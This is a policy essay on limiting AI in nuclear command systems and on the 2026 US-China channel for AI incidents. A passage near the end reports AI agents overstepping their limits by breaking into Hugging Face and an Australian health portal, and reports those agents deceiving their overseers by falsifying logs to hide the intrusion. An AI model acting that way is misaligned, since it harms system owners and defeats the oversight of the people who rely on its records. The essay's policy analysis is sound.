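| Doctrine statement | Who decides, and under what conditions | Everyone | A standard for judging later statements and leaks |
| Crisis channel | That something has happened, and the sender's account of it | The members of the channel | Whether the account fits its own evidence |

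Definitions matter because governments use the same terms differently. According to SIPRI, China applies the term NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) mainly to the software of its command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for watching, planning, deciding and directing forces. If both promised to keep AI out of NC3, their promises would cover different systems. SIPRI recommends discussing human control over particular nuclear functions, separately from the long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons. It also suggests a UN study to collect states' views on the most urgent risks.

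Once states agreed on definitions, they could draw up a list of excluded functions. SIPRI considers a ban on autonomous systems that carry nuclear weapons the easiest item for such a list, since no state is thought to operate one yet. The ban might have to include aircraft and vessels that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, or a state could get round it by calling its system conventional. Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, so other governments would learn more from its signature than from that of a state with no such project.

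Saltini would set limits according to risk, which she says depends on the model, where the state uses it, and the human control and backup around it. She thinks AI helps most in narrow tasks with a second system to catch its errors. She also distinguishes today's deep-learning models from the rule-based programs that have helped plan launches and guide missiles since the Cold War. A list that banned "AI" without that distinction could put several states in breach as soon as they signed it.

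Listing the tasks that AI will not perform can make a state's rivals suspicious about the tasks it leaves out. If a government excluded AI from transmitting launch orders but didn't mention choosing targets, its rivals would suspect that it wanted AI to choose targets. This may be why governments prefer a general sentence about human control.

In exchanges on testing, states would discuss the weaknesses that make new models risky, such as confident errors and vulnerability to hackers. SIPRI proposes that nuclear-armed states which already cooperate develop common ways to assess AI risks. It compares this to earlier cooperation on permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. A state loses little if a rival's weapons become harder to fire without authorization. States are more likely to share test methods than test results, because a rival who knew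 which inputs confused an early-warning program could use them to deceive it.

Past doctrine statements show how much a few sentences can convey. In 2003 India announced that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that an executive council would advise it. Other governments could learn from this who had to make the decision, but not what software advised them. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the technology had not been fully studied. Since his reason was technical, the position could change as the technology improves.

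Critics think such assurances may do harm by seeming to settle the matter. In a December 2024 article cited by SIPRI, Saltini and a co-author argued that human-control commitments without benchmarks and governance offer "little more than an illusion of safety". That is a fair criticism of the statements made so far, but less so of a statement detailed enough that a later leak could contradict it.

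For crises, SIPRI recommends adapting existing hotlines and adding links between pairs of states for incidents involving AI. It mentions India and Pakistan, whose armed conflict in May 2025 brought many AI-generated fakes. A government could use such a link to say that a video of its leader ordering an attack was false. The recipient would have to decide whether to believe the denial, but would have heard it before responding. IST is working on CATALINK, a resilient global communications system for crises.

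### What non-nuclear states can do

The Netherlands and South Korea, both non-nuclear-weapon states, hosted the first two summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. SIPRI considers a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic while relations are so poor, but thinks that REAIM and an existing series of working groups on nuclear disarmament could develop ideas. Both include nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states.

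Saltini wants the European Union to lead the discussion at REAIM and to bring AI into the meetings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). EU members would first have to settle their own differences, since Austria was among the states that submitted resolution 80/23 and France voted against it. A common European position might therefore be mild, but it would have the consent of France, a nuclear-weapon state.

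Non-nuclear states can also administer these measures. Under the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, more than 140 states have committed to notify one another of their ballistic missile and space rocket launches. Austria handles the notifications and needs no secret information to do so. A similar office could circulate national statements on AI in nuclear command and identify the states that had not sent one.

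EU rules sort civilian AI systems by risk and place heavier duties on the suppliers of the riskier ones. SIPRI suggests that states could take the same approach to testing AI in nuclear systems, even in classified settings. The EU's law exempts military uses, so it could not require this. But a non-nuclear government could ask why an AI system used for nuclear early warning should meet a lower standard than one used in a power station.

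In 2010 the NPT review conference encouraged the five nuclear-weapon states to agree on a standard reporting form as a confidence-building measure. Non-nuclear states could propose questions for these reports, such as whether an AI assessment can reach the leader before a person has compared it with a second sensor, who may switch the program off, and when they last practised doing so. The answers alone would prove nothing, but if an answer changed or was missing in a later report, other governments would know that something might have changed. The four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty would not have to answer.

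Allies of nuclear-armed states can ask about AI in private. Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO regularly consult the United States about its nuclear forces, and several European air forces train to deliver American nuclear bombs. Those countries' governments have an interest in knowing whether software helped to write an order that their pilots might receive. But allies depend on American protection, which limits how hard they can press, and they couldn't pass a confidential answer on to countries outside these alliances, such as Mexico or Egypt.

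Refusing to sign can also influence a declaration, though not always as the objectors might wish. SIPRI reports that officials from non-nuclear states questioned a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023. Some feared, as Zimbabwe later did about resolution 80/23, that the sentence would make nuclear use seem legitimate. The United States wanted wide support and left the sentence out. The objectors avoided endorsing nuclear use, but the declaration lost its only commitment on human control of nuclear weapons.

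### The problem with closed talks

If Russia and the United States told Norway that they had reassured each other about their command software, Norway could not judge whether this was true, just as it could not judge the record of a zero-knowledge warhead test. States such as Zimbabwe want nuclear-weapon states to account for themselves to all countries, and closed talks cannot provide that accountability. A secret understanding may also benefit the participants at other countries' expense, for instance by protecting a system both want to build.

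Officials do not describe their failures in front of an audience. An officer might tell a counterpart that a program had mistaken a satellite for a missile, but would be unlikely to tell delegates from nearly every country. Even in private talks, each side is also collecting intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 former American officials recommended talks with China on AI safety partly because the United States could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that recommendation too, and will be careful about what they say.

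Both arguments are sound, and the 1988 agreement shows one way to accommodate both. Its text is public, so any government can read what the two countries have promised each other, but the notices they exchange are private. States that discuss AI in nuclear command could publish their definitions, the categories of incident they report and the number of messages they exchange in a year. Publishing this information would not expose any particular failure, but it would let outsiders ask why a channel had gone unused.

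### The US-China incident channel

China and the United States have begun to set up a channel for AI incidents, though neither has published rules for it. Their presidents agreed in May 2026 to a new round of talks on AI safety. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, where the two sides considered a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

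The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. Both texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), include a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses AI. According to ABC News, the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

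Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ somewhat on which incidents the channel would cover. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expects it to be used when, for example, an AI agent breaks into websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the governments will concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

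Triolo also explains that before the first message, each government needs a domestic rule that makes AI companies report serious incidents to it, and the two governments then need a common threshold for telling each other. Without the domestic rule, officials might learn of an incident from the country it had harmed. Even the company may not know everything that happened. When agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

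By mid-November 2026, the two governments had left much more open than the missile notices do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

| | Missile notices since 1988 | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| What requires a message | Any launch of a listed type of missile | "Incidents", with no published threshold |
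| When | At least 24 hours before the launch | "Prompt" warning, with no published deadline |
| Who handles it | Permanent centres in both countries | No public information |
| Would the other side notice a missing message? | Usually, with satellites and radars | Sometimes, if the incident reached its own networks |

The channel could still work well for the incidents Triolo describes. An agent that breaks into a Chinese server leaves traces there, so the American government would risk exposure if it kept quiet, and Beijing would have some reason to believe a prompt warning. A fault inside an American command centre would leave no trace in China, so Washington could safely hide it and Beijing would learn little from silence.

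The channel does not include third countries. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data, but the channel would not oblige anyone to warn the Australian government.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Trump told reporters that both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

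On 20 November Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Only the first wording clearly covers a drone choosing a target.

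Either version goes beyond the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which concerned only the use of nuclear weapons. The White House published the 2024 wording, but no written statement from the Shenzhen talks contains the new understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Other governments should change their estimates very little in response to an oral promise that one side describes in two ways, because such a promise is easy to make and a violation would be hard to identify.

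Some observers value the meetings more than their results. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of IST argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking". Chris McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit are close to the most that the relationship allows, but he also thinks dialogue could build confidence and help both sides understand the risks. The missile notices partly support this view, since officers on both sides have practised with them for decades, although those officers had a fixed rule to practise.

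The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese *United Daily News* (2026). They prepared it through their economic and trade channels, and Bessent and He had led the September round. Finance officials can negotiate a threshold for cyber incidents with help from technical staff. They do not run nuclear forces, so questions about AI in nuclear command may fit better into the separate work on military crisis communications.
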